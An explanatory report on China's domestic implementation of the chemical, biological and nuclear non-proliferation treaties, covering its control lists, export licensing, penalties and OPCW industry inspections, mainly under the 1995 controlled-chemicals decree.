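# How China carries out the chemical, biological and nuclear non-proliferation treaties at home

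## The treaties, and what it means to implement them in China

China belongs to the three main treaties against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1984, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1997. It has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). Treaties bind governments, so to carry them out a government needs domestic laws that bind the companies and laboratories that make precursor chemicals, culture pathogens or machine rocket parts. China put most of these rules in place between 1995 and 2002, including lists of controlled goods, export licences, reporting duties and penalties, and has revised them several times since. Observers disagree about how well the system works, especially about enforcement. China's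 record also offers some evidence of how it might carry out an international agreement on artificial intelligence.

### What each treaty asks for at home

The CWC requires the most of its member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, publishes the text as *Chemical Weapons Convention*, with about 45 pages of articles and more than a hundred pages of annexes. Article I bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Under Articles III to V, a state must declare and destroy any chemical weapons and weapons plants it has.

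For a country with a big chemical industry, most of the continuing work comes from Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers factories making chemicals for peaceful purposes. An annex sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors into three lists, or schedules, with the tightest rules for Schedule 1. Each party must report on the relevant chemicals and plants within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and again every year. It must also let OPCW inspectors into the plants.

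Article VII requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids to states, back the ban with penal legislation, and extend that legislation to its nationals abroad. Each party must also name a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and report the measures it has taken. According to an OPCW note on national legislation, the penalties may be criminal or administrative, so a fine from a ministry can meet the requirement. The OPCW explains that how much new law a state needs depends on its constitution, its existing laws and the extent of its chemical industry.

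The BWC is much shorter, with only 15 articles, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) summarises on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article III forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons. Article IV requires each party to take "any national measures necessary" to prohibit and prevent them at home, but lets the party choose those measures. The treaty has no schedules of agents, no duty to declare laboratories and no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a breach can consult it under Article V, or ask the UN Security Council, where China has a veto, to investigate under Article VI. Parties later agreed to exchange information every year in returns called confidence-building measures, which nobody verifies.

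The NPT classes China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested its first bomb in 1964, before the treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967 (Article IX). Parties without nuclear-weapon status must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activity (Article III.1), which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. China has no such duty, but it has volunteered civilian facilities for IAEA safeguards.

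That leaves China with few obligations. Article I bars it from handing nuclear weapons to anyone, or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. Article VI commits it to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Article III.2 matters most for Chinese exporters. It allows a party to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing, using or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the material concerned comes under safeguards. This is a weaker condition than full-scope safeguards, which would cover all the buyer's nuclear activities. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, has no article on domestic legislation comparable to the CWC's.

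Article III of the CTBT, in the text that the Centre for International Law reproduces as *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), requires each party to prohibit nuclear explosions by anyone on its territory, set up a National Authority and report what it has done. Article IV provides for a worldwide network of monitoring stations and for on-site inspections. None of this binds China yet. According to *Text of the Treaty*, from the CTBTO, the Vienna body preparing for the treaty to take effect, that will happen 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, and China is one of those that have not. In the meantime, China observes a moratorium on testing and hosts monitoring stations.

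### Resolution 1540 and the supplier groups

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which closes some of these gaps. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds all states, whichever treaties they have joined. It mainly targets non-state actors, which are people or organisations acting without a state's lawful authority, such as smugglers or terrorist groups. States must adopt and enforce laws that stop such actors from making, acquiring, moving or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (paragraph 2). They must also control materials that could be used to make these weapons, through accounting, physical protection, border checks, export and trans-shipment controls, end-user checks and penalties (paragraph 3).

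The resolution gave China an explicit duty to legislate in the nuclear field, which the NPT had not done. It also extends to missiles and other "means of delivery", a subject on which China had made only political pledges. The resolution is less demanding on control lists, as paragraph 6 only calls on states to develop them "when necessary". China had little to write from scratch, since by 2004 it already had export regulations in every field the resolution covers.

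Much of the detail in national control lists comes from supplier groups, which are groups of exporting states that agree on common lists and conditions of sale without signing a treaty. The Zangger Committee, which China joined in 1997, lists the nuclear goods that trigger the safeguards condition in NPT Article III.2. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which China also takes part, covers a wider range of nuclear goods and also dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and their components, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use technology. China is outside the last three, but its State Council Information Office says in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that China "maintains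 contacts" with them.

### Implementation, enforcement, compliance and verification

People arguing about China's record often conflate four things that need separate evidence. To distinguish them, suppose a trading company in a Chinese port sells a few tonnes of a listed chemical to a buyer abroad and ships it without a licence.

*Implementation* means turning an international duty into domestic rules, offices and routine practice. In this case, it consisted of the regulation requiring a licence, the control list naming the chemical, the office handling applications and the customs officer trained to ask for the licence, all in place before the ship sailed.

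*Enforcement* means detecting, investigating and punishing violations of the domestic rules, which a state can rarely do even when its rules are excellent. If a company exports goods illegally, officials have to notice the shipment, establish what it was and who sent it, and then fine the company or pass the case to prosecutors.

*Compliance* concerns whether the state's own conduct matches what the treaty requires. The company has broken Chinese law, but whether China has broken the CWC depends on what its officials did. If they had a proper ban in place and punished the company once they learned of the sale, one illegal shipment would hardly put the state in breach. If they routinely ignored such sales, that would be harder to reconcile with Article VI, which requires each party to adopt "the necessary measures" to restrict toxic chemicals to permitted purposes. And if a ministry had arranged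 the sale to supply a foreign weapons programme, China would have violated Article I.

*Verification* is a check by an outside body or another state that a duty is being met. OPCW inspectors might visit the factory that made the chemical and compare its records with China's declaration, or the importing country might declare a purchase that is missing from China's figures. Neither check is aimed at export licences, and both could miss a small sale through a middleman. Another government might learn of the sale through its intelligence services and impose sanctions on the company. Those sanctions would enforce that government's law, not China's, even if they were the only public sign of the sale.

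Official documents tend to give the most detail on implementation. For example, the 1540 Committee, the Security Council body that follows up Resolution 1540, has a table, or matrix, that matches Chinese laws to each of the resolution's requirements. The Committee draws mainly on China's own reports and warns that its matrices "are not a tool for measuring compliance". For the ban on possessing biological weapons, for example, the matrix cites Article 9 of the Criminal Law, a general clause that applies the code to offences under international treaties. This entry shows that a legal text exists, but not whether prosecutors have ever used it.

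### Laws, regulations and measures

Chinese rules on these subjects come in three main forms. Laws come from the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee, which meets between the legislature's annual sessions. Regulations (*tiaoli*) come from the State Council, China's cabinet, and rank below laws. Measures (*banfa*) usually come from ministries, rank below regulations and set out procedures, such as how to apply for a licence. Ministries also issue "detailed rules" for applying a particular regulation.

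All of these appear together in a list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Non-proliferation and Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2025). Control lists are often updated separately from the regulations they belong to, so new substances can come under control without a change to the regulation itself. For example, the ministry gives 2011 as the latest update of the controlled-chemicals regulations and 2020 as that of the attached list of chemicals.

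Most of the early export rules were State Council regulations. A general Export Control Law followed only in 2020, and new dual-use regulations in 2024. In China only a law can create a crime, not a regulation. Penalties for unlicensed export therefore fall into two tiers, according to *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2003), a white paper by China's State Council Information Office. Courts try serious cases under the Criminal Law, for smuggling or illegal business operation among other offences. In other cases, the responsible ministry can issue a warning, confiscate the proceeds, impose a fine or take away the exporter's trading licence.

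### When China joined, and when the rules came

To join a treaty, the Chinese government signs it, the Standing Committee approves ratification, and the government then completes the process by depositing a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary. A state that joins a treaty after it has entered into force can skip signature and deposit an instrument of accession, as China did with the BWC and the NPT. Official lists sometimes don't distinguish between signing a treaty and joining it. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper includes the CTBT in its annex of treaties that China "has joined", although China has only signed it.

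The deposit dates below and the date of the CTBT signature come from the 1540 Committee's matrix. The year the Standing Committee approved the CWC (1996) comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the date of the IAEA safeguards agreement comes from the ministry's treaty list. The early domestic rules are those in the 2003 white paper.

| Treaty or pledge | Date China joined | First domestic rule | Outside checks |
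|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Acceded: deposit 15 November 1984 | Measures on veterinary bacteria cultures, 1980; export regulations, October 2002 | No inspectors; yearly returns that nobody verifies |
| NPT | Acceded: deposit 9 March 1992 | Nuclear materials regulations, 1987; nuclear export regulations, 1997 | None required of China; voluntary IAEA safeguards agreement in force since September 1989 |
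| CWC | Signed 1993; legislature approved 1996; deposit 25 April 1997 | Controlled-chemicals regulations, 1995 | OPCW inspections, based on yearly declarations |
| CTBT | Signed 24 September 1996; not ratified | None on the Foreign Ministry's 2025 list | Monitoring stations; on-site inspections only after entry into force |
| Missile export pledges | Declared 1992, 1994 and 2000 | Missile export regulations, August 2002 | None |
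| Resolution 1540 | Binding since 28 April 2004 | Earlier rules already in place | Committee reviews national reports; China's first is dated 4 October 2004 |

The time between China's commitment to a treaty and its domestic regulations varies a great deal. The chemical regulations came two years before China deposited its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. China's first declaration was due within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, so a ministry needed the legal power to demand figures from factories well before that period began.

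China issued its nuclear materials regulations in 1987, five years before it joined the NPT, so they cannot have resulted from that treaty. The 2003 white paper links them to China's entry into the IAEA in 1984. China did not issue rules on nuclear exports, which Article III.2 of the NPT governs, until 1997. It made its missile pledge in 1992 and issued a regulation ten years later. The longest delay was in the biological field, where China issued its first regulations on exporting dual-use agents and equipment 18 years after accession.

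In those years, laws on infectious disease, quarantine and veterinary medicine already governed the handling of pathogens inside China. The State Council Information Office wrote in 2003 that under the planned economy the state had controlled exports mainly through administrative measures, and that these had been effective. That is plausible for a time when only a handful of state companies exported, but it is hard to test. Outsiders can see little of the internal orders, whereas they can compare a published control list with those of other countries.

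## The controlled-chemicals regulations

China carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention at home mainly through Decree 190, *中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例* (1995), which the State Council issued on 27 December 1995, 16 months before China deposited its ratification. The decree has 27 short articles, and English translations use either "controlled" or "monitored" for the chemicals it covers. Preparations had begun by 1994, when the State Council's general office issued a notice circulating the chemical ministry's proposals for preparing for the treaty. Trial rules on how companies report their data, *全国监控化学品数据申报和《禁止化学武器公约》宣布工作规范（试行）*, still cite that notice among their legal bases.

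The decree controls chemicals through licensing and a published list, which sorts them into categories. A chemical's category determines what permission a company needs before making, using or trading in it. Factory managers and customs officers can look up a substance by name, so they do not have to judge for themselves whether it is dangerous. Such a list does not cover a dangerous chemical until someone adds it, and China has extended its chemical lists several times.

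### Four categories and three schedules

Article 3 of the decree sets up four categories of chemicals. The first three follow the treaty's three schedules, and the fourth corresponds to what the treaty calls discrete organic chemicals, a very broad class of carbon compounds, most of them unscheduled. The treaty covers plants that make these compounds because some of the plants could switch to more dangerous products. The categories also match Parts VI to IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, which govern member states' yearly declarations, as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) explains.

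| Category in the decree | Treaty counterpart | Production | Use inside China | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: usable as chemical weapons | Schedule 1 | Only in small facilities that the ministry designates | Ministry approves | State Council approves |
| 2: precursors of chemical weapons | Schedule 2 | Ministry permit | Province approves | Ministry approves |
| 3: main raw materials for chemical weapons | Schedule 3 | Ministry permit | No permit | Ministry approves |
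| 4: specific organic chemicals, except explosives and pure hydrocarbons | Discrete organic chemicals | Ministry permit if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine; otherwise a filing with the province | No permit | No approval under the decree |

The categories do not match the schedules exactly. The decree describes Category 3 as raw materials, but Schedule 3 also includes phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. In 1998, China also added ten chemicals to Category 3 that are not on Schedule 3. Within Category 4, the decree is stricter about compounds of phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine because many chemical-warfare agents contain at least one of these elements.

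The production permits go further than the treaty, which does not require states to license plants. They also help the ministry prepare its declarations, because a ministry that has approved every plant already has a register of them.

### Making, storing and using the chemicals

Article 6 allows the production of Category 1 chemicals only for research, medical care, making pharmaceuticals, and protection, which covers work on defences against chemical weapons. The ministry in charge of the chemical industry must approve production and designate the facility. This was the Ministry of Chemical Industry in 1995 and is now the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also houses the national office for implementing the treaty.

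Article 8 requires the ministry's approval before anyone builds, enlarges or converts a plant for chemicals in Category 2, Category 3 or the stricter part of Category 4. Provincial officials then inspect the finished plant, and the ministry must approve it again before production starts. The company also needs a special production permit under Article 7. A plant for the remaining Category 4 chemicals only has to file with the province before it begins production.

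Anyone storing controlled chemicals must keep them in a dedicated chemical warehouse with assigned staff, and must check and register everything that goes in or out (Articles 9 and 10). If any go missing, the company must immediately tell the police and the provincial department. It cannot dispose of spoiled or expired stock until the province has approved a plan (Article 11).

The controls on users loosen from Category 1 to Category 3. A laboratory that wants a Category 1 chemical needs the ministry's approval and must buy from a designated producer (Article 12). A factory that wants a Category 2 chemical needs the province's approval and must buy from a designated dealer (Article 13). Category 3 has no equivalent permit. All users must keep to the purpose they declared (Article 19). Those using Categories 1 and 2 must also report regularly how much they consumed and how much final product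 they made from it (Article 20). With both figures, officials can check whether a factory is consuming more of a precursor than its output requires.

### Who may export, and who approves

Only firms that the chemical and trade ministries have designated may import or export chemicals in Categories 1 to 3, or the technology and special equipment for making those in Categories 2 and 3 (Article 14). Other companies must hire one of these firms as an agent. Medeiros (2005), in *Chasing the Dragon*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, counted three authorised exporters: Sinochem, China Haohua and a dye works in Dalian that could sell only one Schedule 3 chemical. Limiting the trade to a few firms gives officials fewer to watch. But Medeiros could not establish whether Sinochem's authorisation also covered its numerous subsidiaries. If it did, that would have been a major weakness.

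Every export in these three categories needs a guarantee from the importing country's government, or from a body it has authorised, that the goods will not go on to a third country. The guarantee must also limit the use of Category 1 chemicals to the four permitted purposes (Article 17) and rule out the use of Category 2 and 3 chemicals to produce chemical weapons (Article 18). A government guarantee is probably harder to fake than a private buyer's end-user certificate, and China can hold that government responsible if the goods are diverted. But the guarantee offers little protection if the government itself wants chemical weapons.

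For a Category 1 export, MIIT gives an opinion and the State Council decides. For Categories 2 and 3, MIIT decides alone. In either case, the exporter takes the approval to the Ministry of Commerce, which issues the licence. In the text of Medeiros's study, Schedule 2 exports also go to the State Council, but in the study's flow chart only Schedule 1 exports do, which agrees with the decree. Imports of Category 1 chemicals also need the State Council's approval, but one English translation, the State Council's *Administrative Rules on Monitored Chemicals of the People's Republic of China* (1995), omits this step.

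Neither the decree nor its current detailed rules contain the convention's ban, in force since 2000, on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-member states. MIIT therefore has to apply the ban through separate notices or by refusing individual applications. The ban affects few destinations, since the convention had 193 parties by July 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

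### An example: triethanolamine

Manufacturers use triethanolamine in cosmetics, detergents and cement additives. It is also on Schedule 3 of the treaty, which places it in Category 3 in China. Suppose a company wants to build a plant to make it and export some of the output. The deadlines below come from MIIT's current detailed rules for applying the decree, *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018), in force since 1 January 2019.

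1. Before building anything, the company applies to the industry department of its province. The department has 20 working days to review the application, and MIIT has another 20 to decide.
2. Within 40 working days of finishing construction, the company asks the province for an acceptance inspection. The plant fails if its rated capacity is 150% or more of the design capacity, which discourages companies from building something much larger than officials approved. A company that fails has six months to fix the problem and apply again. If the plant passes, MIIT must still confirm the result.
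3. The company applies for its production permit. It needs suitable premises, equipment and trained staff, the ability to carry out treaty duties, and five years without a record of illegally making, trading or using controlled chemicals. Experts chosen by the province assess the site, and the province and MIIT again have 20 working days each. The permit lasts five years.
4. Once the plant is running, the company reports its past and planned production every year. If it expects to exceed the plan, it must report this at least 20 working days beforehand. It must keep production records for at least a year. Above a threshold set in the treaty, it must also admit OPCW inspectors, as a Category 3 plant in Shanghai did in November 2026 according to an inspection notice, MIIT's *上海江苏三企业通过禁止化学武器组织现场视察* (2026).
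5. To sell abroad, the company hires a designated exporter. This firm sends MIIT an application form, the original contract and the foreign government's guarantee, which must state the chemical, the quantity, the end use, and the end user's name and address. MIIT has 20 working days to decide.
6. The exporter takes MIIT's approval to the Ministry of Commerce, obtains an export licence and presents it to customs.

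The official deadlines for plant approval and the production permit add up to 80 working days, or about four months. The wait is likely to be longer, because these deadlines exclude site visits and the acceptance inspection has no deadline.

In this example, officials mostly scrutinize the factory and the border. A Chinese firm can buy, use or resell the triethanolamine within China without a permit, so officials may know who made it and who exported it but not who handled it in between. The rules also let MIIT exempt products that contain only a low concentration of a controlled chemical, such as face cream, from reporting and trade licensing. Without an exemption, exporters of these products might need a guarantee from a foreign government.

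### What China has added since 1995

The decree has hardly changed, but its accompanying rules and lists have. The first detailed rules, the Ministry of Chemical Industry's *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (1997), came out on 10 March 1997, seven weeks before the treaty took effect. They expressly applied to foreign-owned companies, joint ventures and sole traders. Their definition of "special equipment" included anything that came into contact with a controlled chemical, and anything made of high-nickel alloys or other special corrosion-resistant materials. The 2018 rules dropped this part of the definition, perhaps because separate dual-use controls by then covered such equipment.

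In June 1998 China added ten chemicals from the Australia Group's list to Category 3. China has not joined the group, a supplier group whose controls apply only to exports. Category 3 also subjected the chemicals to production permits and plant approvals within China, so for these ten China's rules were stricter than the group's. However, China adopted only part of the group's list at that point.

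The decree refers serious cases to prosecutors (Article 25), but as a regulation it could not create a crime. In December 2001 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the third amendment to the Criminal Law. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the amendment was concerned mainly with terrorism and made it a crime to illegally manufacture, transport, stockpile or use toxic substances in ways that endanger public safety. On that description, the offence depends on danger to the public, not on whether the substance is a chemical weapon. It fits someone preparing a poison attack better than a trader who illicitly ships a precursor abroad, whom prosecutors would more naturally charge with smuggling or illegal business operations. The OPCW nevertheless includes China among the states whose legislation covers all key areas for enforcing the convention, a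 classification based on the states' own reports.

The decree also left a gap in export controls, because a weapons programme needs production equipment as well as chemicals. On 18 October 2002, China issued the *Measures on Export Control of Certain Chemicals and Related Equipment and Technologies*, which took effect on 19 November, according to Arms Control Today's *China Issues Chem-Bio Export Control Laws* (2002). The measures covered further dual-use chemicals, as well as related equipment and technology, and made the trade ministry responsible for licensing.

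The 2002 measures differed from Decree 190 in several ways. Any company registered with the trade ministry could apply for a licence without going through a designated agent. The recipient gave the guarantee, and the ministry had 45 working days to decide, unless the case was important enough to go to the State Council. Article 16, a catch-all clause that Decree 190 lacks, barred exporters from selling anything, listed or not, if they knew or should have known that the recipient would use it for chemical weapons or to make their precursors.

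For the next 22 years, exporters had to work out which of the two systems covered their product. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) repealed the 2002 measures from 1 December 2024 and brought all kinds of dual-use goods under one set of rules. The Foreign Ministry's English account of August 2025 still describes the 2002 measures as part of the system, but its Chinese list of laws from the same month, *中国防扩散和出口管制法律法规* (2025), omits them. Controlled chemicals remain under Decree 190. Under Article 47 of the 2024 regulation, MIIT must apply the Export Control Law and the new regulation to matters the decree does not cover.

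The State Council has amended Decree 190 only once, in January 2011, as part of a general clean-up of old regulations. The amendment updated a reference to the legislation on public-order offences but did not change the fines.

MIIT's 2018 rewrite of the detailed rules went much further. The ministry explained its reasons in a note on the draft, *关于《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则（修订征求意见稿）的说明* (posted in 2021). As the destruction of the world's chemical weapons stockpiles neared completion, the OPCW was turning its attention to industry, and China had more industrial facilities subject to inspection than any other country. The 1997 rules also did not fully specify the conditions, procedures and deadlines for permits. The new rules set these out and tightened supervision of Category 2 chemicals. Dealers and their customers must now check each other's permits and keep copies, and dealers must report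 their sales every January and July.

Local officials can enforce these duties only if they know which companies to supervise. The Xinjiang Department of Industry and Information Technology passed the 2018 rules on to local offices in its *关于转发《〈中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例〉实施细则》的通知*, which described an industry with many small, scattered firms of uneven technical quality. The department told the offices to find out which companies in their areas made or used controlled chemicals, so at least in Xinjiang the register of companies was still incomplete more than two decades after the decree took effect.

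The current list of chemicals, MIIT's *List of Various Chemicals Subject to Supervision and Control* (2020), dates from 3 June 2020. MIIT probably issued it then because the first additions to the treaty's Schedule 1, which included Novichok nerve agents, took effect four days later.

Decree 190 still stands in its 2011 version, and the latest change is to guidance for companies. On 29 October 2026, MIIT invited comments on a draft guide to help exporters of controlled chemicals set up internal compliance systems, as the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai reported in *工信部公开征求《监控化学品出口管制内部合规指南（征求意见稿）》意见* (2026). Comments closed on 28 November. MIIT based the draft on the Export Control Law, the 2024 regulation, the 2018 rules and Decree 190.

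### Are the fines large enough to matter?

The fines below come from the decree and the 2018 rules. The dollar amounts use the rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar given with the English translation of the 2024 regulation.

| Offence | Fine | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal production, if the company misses the deadline to correct it | Up to 200,000 yuan ($29,000) | Decree, Article 21 |
| Illegal use, if the user misses the deadline to correct it | Up to 50,000 yuan ($7,400) | Decree, Article 22 |
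| Illegal trade | One to two times the illegal turnover | Decree, Article 23 |
| Hiding data or obstructing Chinese officials | Up to 50,000 yuan ($7,400) | Decree, Article 24 |
| Building a plant without approval | 10,000 to 30,000 yuan ($1,500 to $4,400) | 2018 rules, Article 47 |
| Using a false contract or guarantee to get trade approval | 10,000 to 30,000 yuan ($1,500 to $4,400) | 2018 rules, Article 52 |
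| Refusing or obstructing an OPCW inspection | Up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) | 2018 rules, Article 54 |

Most of these fines are trivial for a sizeable chemical company. An unlicensed producer that stops when officials order it to would pay no fine under Article 21. The decree's caps date from 1995, and inflation has since reduced their value.

These fines are low compared with those in newer Chinese rules. Under the 2024 dual-use regulation, an exporter that fails to meet its reporting duties faces a fine of at least 500,000 yuan in a serious case. A company that accepts a foreign government's export-control inspection without permission can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or up to 3 million in a serious case, which is 100 times the maximum for turning away OPCW inspectors. The comparison is imperfect because ministries have limited power to set fines in their own rules and officials have other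 ways to make a company admit inspectors. But the fines alone give a company little reason to let the OPCW in.

The other penalties are more serious. If a company illegally sells 1 million yuan's worth of a controlled chemical, officials can confiscate the goods and its illegal gains and fine it another 1 to 2 million yuan. In serious cases of illegal production, the provincial government can order the company to halt production. Renewing a permit also requires the same five-year clean record as a first application, so a single recorded violation could stop a plant from making its main product once its permit runs out. This gives officials considerable power over established manufacturers, but less over a small trading firm with no plant or permit to lose.

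It is also unclear which fine applies to an unlicensed export. Article 23 of the decree could cover it as illegal trade. But neither the decree nor the 2018 rules sets a specific penalty for exporting without a licence, so MIIT could treat this as a gap and apply the tougher penalties in the Export Control Law.

### Whom the rules bind

Hong Kong and Macao issue their own rules on these chemicals and send their declarations to the OPCW through the central government. It is less clear whether the mainland decree binds the armed forces. The treaty binds the whole Chinese state, including its military. Article 2 of the decree applies to production, trade and use anywhere on Chinese territory, and no article exempts military units.

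However, the decree gives the powers to inspect and punish to civilian departments under the State Council and the provinces. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which did not issue the decree. A provincial industry department seems unlikely to fine an army laboratory or order it to stop work. More recent legislation deals with the military explicitly. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's Export Control Law (*中华人民共和国出口管制法*, 2020) divides export control between departments of the State Council and of the Central Military Commission. The 2024 regulation's export licensing rules do not apply where "military regulations" provide otherwise.

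Whether the military follows the regulations matters most for Category 1 chemicals, because armies do much of the work on masks, detectors and antidotes that counts as protection. The regulations require anyone making a Category 1 chemical for such work to have MIIT's approval and use a facility that MIIT has designated. The published rules do not make clear whether the military follows this procedure or has equivalent orders of its own. MIIT's running count of OPCW inspections covers only civilian industry. It reached 570 in late November 2026, according to MIIT's *浙江安徽三企业通过禁止化学武器组织现场视察* (2026).

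## Chemical declarations and international inspections in China

MIIT passes many of the figures it collects under Decree 190 to the OPCW in The Hague, whose inspectors visit some of the plants to check the figures. China has received more of these inspections than any other country.

### Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections

Each party declares to the OPCW every year what its declarable plants did in the past year and, for scheduled chemicals, what they are expected to do in the year ahead. China's declaration for 2022 listed 1,450 plant sites, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Of these, 1,390 were large enough for the OPCW to inspect, about 28% of the world's inspectable sites.

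In a routine inspection, which requires no accusation against the state, the OPCW sends a team to a declared site to check whether it matches the declaration. Because the OPCW chooses only from declared sites, routine inspections are of little use for finding a secret plant.

Under Article IX of the convention, a party that accuses another of violating it can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. However, it can cover papers and equipment unrelated to chemical weapons and keep the team outside the site for up to 108 hours after arrival.

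### A routine inspection, step by step

If the triethanolamine plant in the earlier example makes 500 tonnes a year, it exceeds both treaty thresholds for Schedule 3 chemicals. A state must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and the OPCW can inspect a site that makes more than 200. The time limits and procedures below come from the treaty's Verification Annex.

The company reports its output through an online system set up by China's National Authority. The provincial industry department checks the figures and forwards them to the national implementation office in MIIT, which combines them with those of all other plants. China's declaration for the past year is due in The Hague by the end of March. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the declaration gives production only as a range, in this case 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

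The OPCW selects Schedule 3 plants for inspection at random, with weightings for geographical spread and for what it knows about each site. It must notify China at least 120 hours before the team reaches the plant. Those five days are long enough for a company to tidy its records or move a few drums, but probably not to rebuild a production line. For Schedule 2 plants, which the OPCW selects according to risk, the minimum notice is 48 hours.

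The inspectors enter China through an airport or other point of entry the government has designated in advance. Chinese officials can check their equipment there, and an official escort takes them to the plant. Managers then have up to three hours to brief the team on the site's layout, processes and safety rules. After the briefing, the inspectors tour the declared plant to check that it matches the declaration and to look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They need China's agreement to examine company records or enter other parts of the site. The visit can last up to 24 hours, compared with 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant.

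The team may also ask for samples, to check that the plant is not making undeclared scheduled chemicals. Plant staff or Chinese officials take the samples while the inspectors watch, and China can keep a duplicate of each. The team normally analyses the samples on site with its own instruments. If the results are ambiguous, samples from a Schedule 3 plant can go to an outside laboratory only with China's agreement.

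The inspectors review their preliminary findings with the Chinese side within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. They have ten days to write a final report, to which China can attach comments. If something remains unclear, the OPCW's Director-General asks China to explain it. If the explanation is not good enough, the Director-General takes the matter to the Executive Council. The reports are confidential, so outsiders usually learn of an inspection only from a short notice by MIIT or a provincial government.

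### How many inspections China has received

By the end of 2016, China had received 467 inspections. Of these, 107 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. China received 39 of the inspections in 2016: eight at Schedule 2 plants, seven at Schedule 3 plants, 13 at other chemical plants and 11 concerning abandoned weapons.

Several Chinese bodies have published later totals. The Foreign Ministry published the April 2023 figures below in its report of that year, and it also published the March 2025 total. The figures for the end of 2024 come from the State Council Information Office. China's ambassador to the OPCW gave the March 2026 figure in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (Shen 2026), and the latest figure comes from MIIT.

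| Date | All inspections | Industry | Abandoned weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 467 | – | 107 |
| April 2023 | 621 | 475 (all Article VI sites) | 146 |
| End of 2024 | 701 | 508 (civilian sites only) | – |
| March 2025 | 710 | – | – |
| March 2026 | – | More than 540 | – |
| Late November 2026 | – | 570 | – |

The industry figures do not all cover the same sites. The Chinese delegation to the OPCW reported in its *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation* (2025) that China received 33 industry inspections in each of three consecutive years. At that rate, the total should have risen by more than 50 between April 2023 and the end of 2024, but the two figures in the table differ by only 33. The likely explanation is that Article VI also covers a military laboratory that works with Schedule 1 chemicals, and that the civilian count leaves out inspections there.

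The pandemic interrupted inspections, and China received only 15 under Article VI in 2022. To help clear the backlog, it opened five temporary points of entry and let inspectors travel between provinces to visit several Schedule 2 plants on one trip.

Thirty-three inspections a year is few for a country of China's size. At that rate, inspectors would need about 42 years to visit each of China's 1,390 inspectable sites once. In March 2026, the UK government (2026) called for the OPCW to return to 241 industry inspections a year worldwide. China's 33 would be about 14% of that total, which is half of China's share of the world's inspectable sites.

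Much of this gap exists because the treaty caps the combined number of inspections at Schedule 3 plants and other chemical plants at 20 a year for any one country. China reached that cap in 2016, so it could double the number of these plants without receiving more inspections at them. Schedule 2 plants have no such national cap, so they probably account for most of the other 13 inspections a year.

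Shen told the Executive Council that the industry inspections had left "zero outstanding issue". The OPCW has not publicly contradicted this, but outsiders cannot check it because the inspection reports are confidential. If the claim is accurate, the plants inspectors visited matched their declarations, or China resolved any discrepancies afterwards. One can infer little from it about sites that China has not declared.

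### China's proposals for changing industry inspections

The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years. In a position paper on industry verification for the May 2023 conference, China (2023) asked for changes to both declarations and inspections.

Part of the paper dealt with honest mistakes in declarations. Inspectors found that states most often misreported a plant's main activities, its capacity for making Schedule 2 chemicals, the product codes for discrete organic chemicals, and the number of plants making them. Companies struggle with discrete organic chemicals because the class is so broad. China therefore compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 of them, with their names, formulas and product codes, and checked it with the OPCW's staff before issuing it in 2019. China suggested that the OPCW build a similar database for all members.

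Trade declarations also often disagree, with one state reporting an export that the other does not report as an import. China attributed this to countries adding up the figures differently, and asked for common rules on transit countries and on shipments sent in one year and received in the next. Better rules would also help inspectors, since false figures are easier to spot when there are fewer accidental errors.

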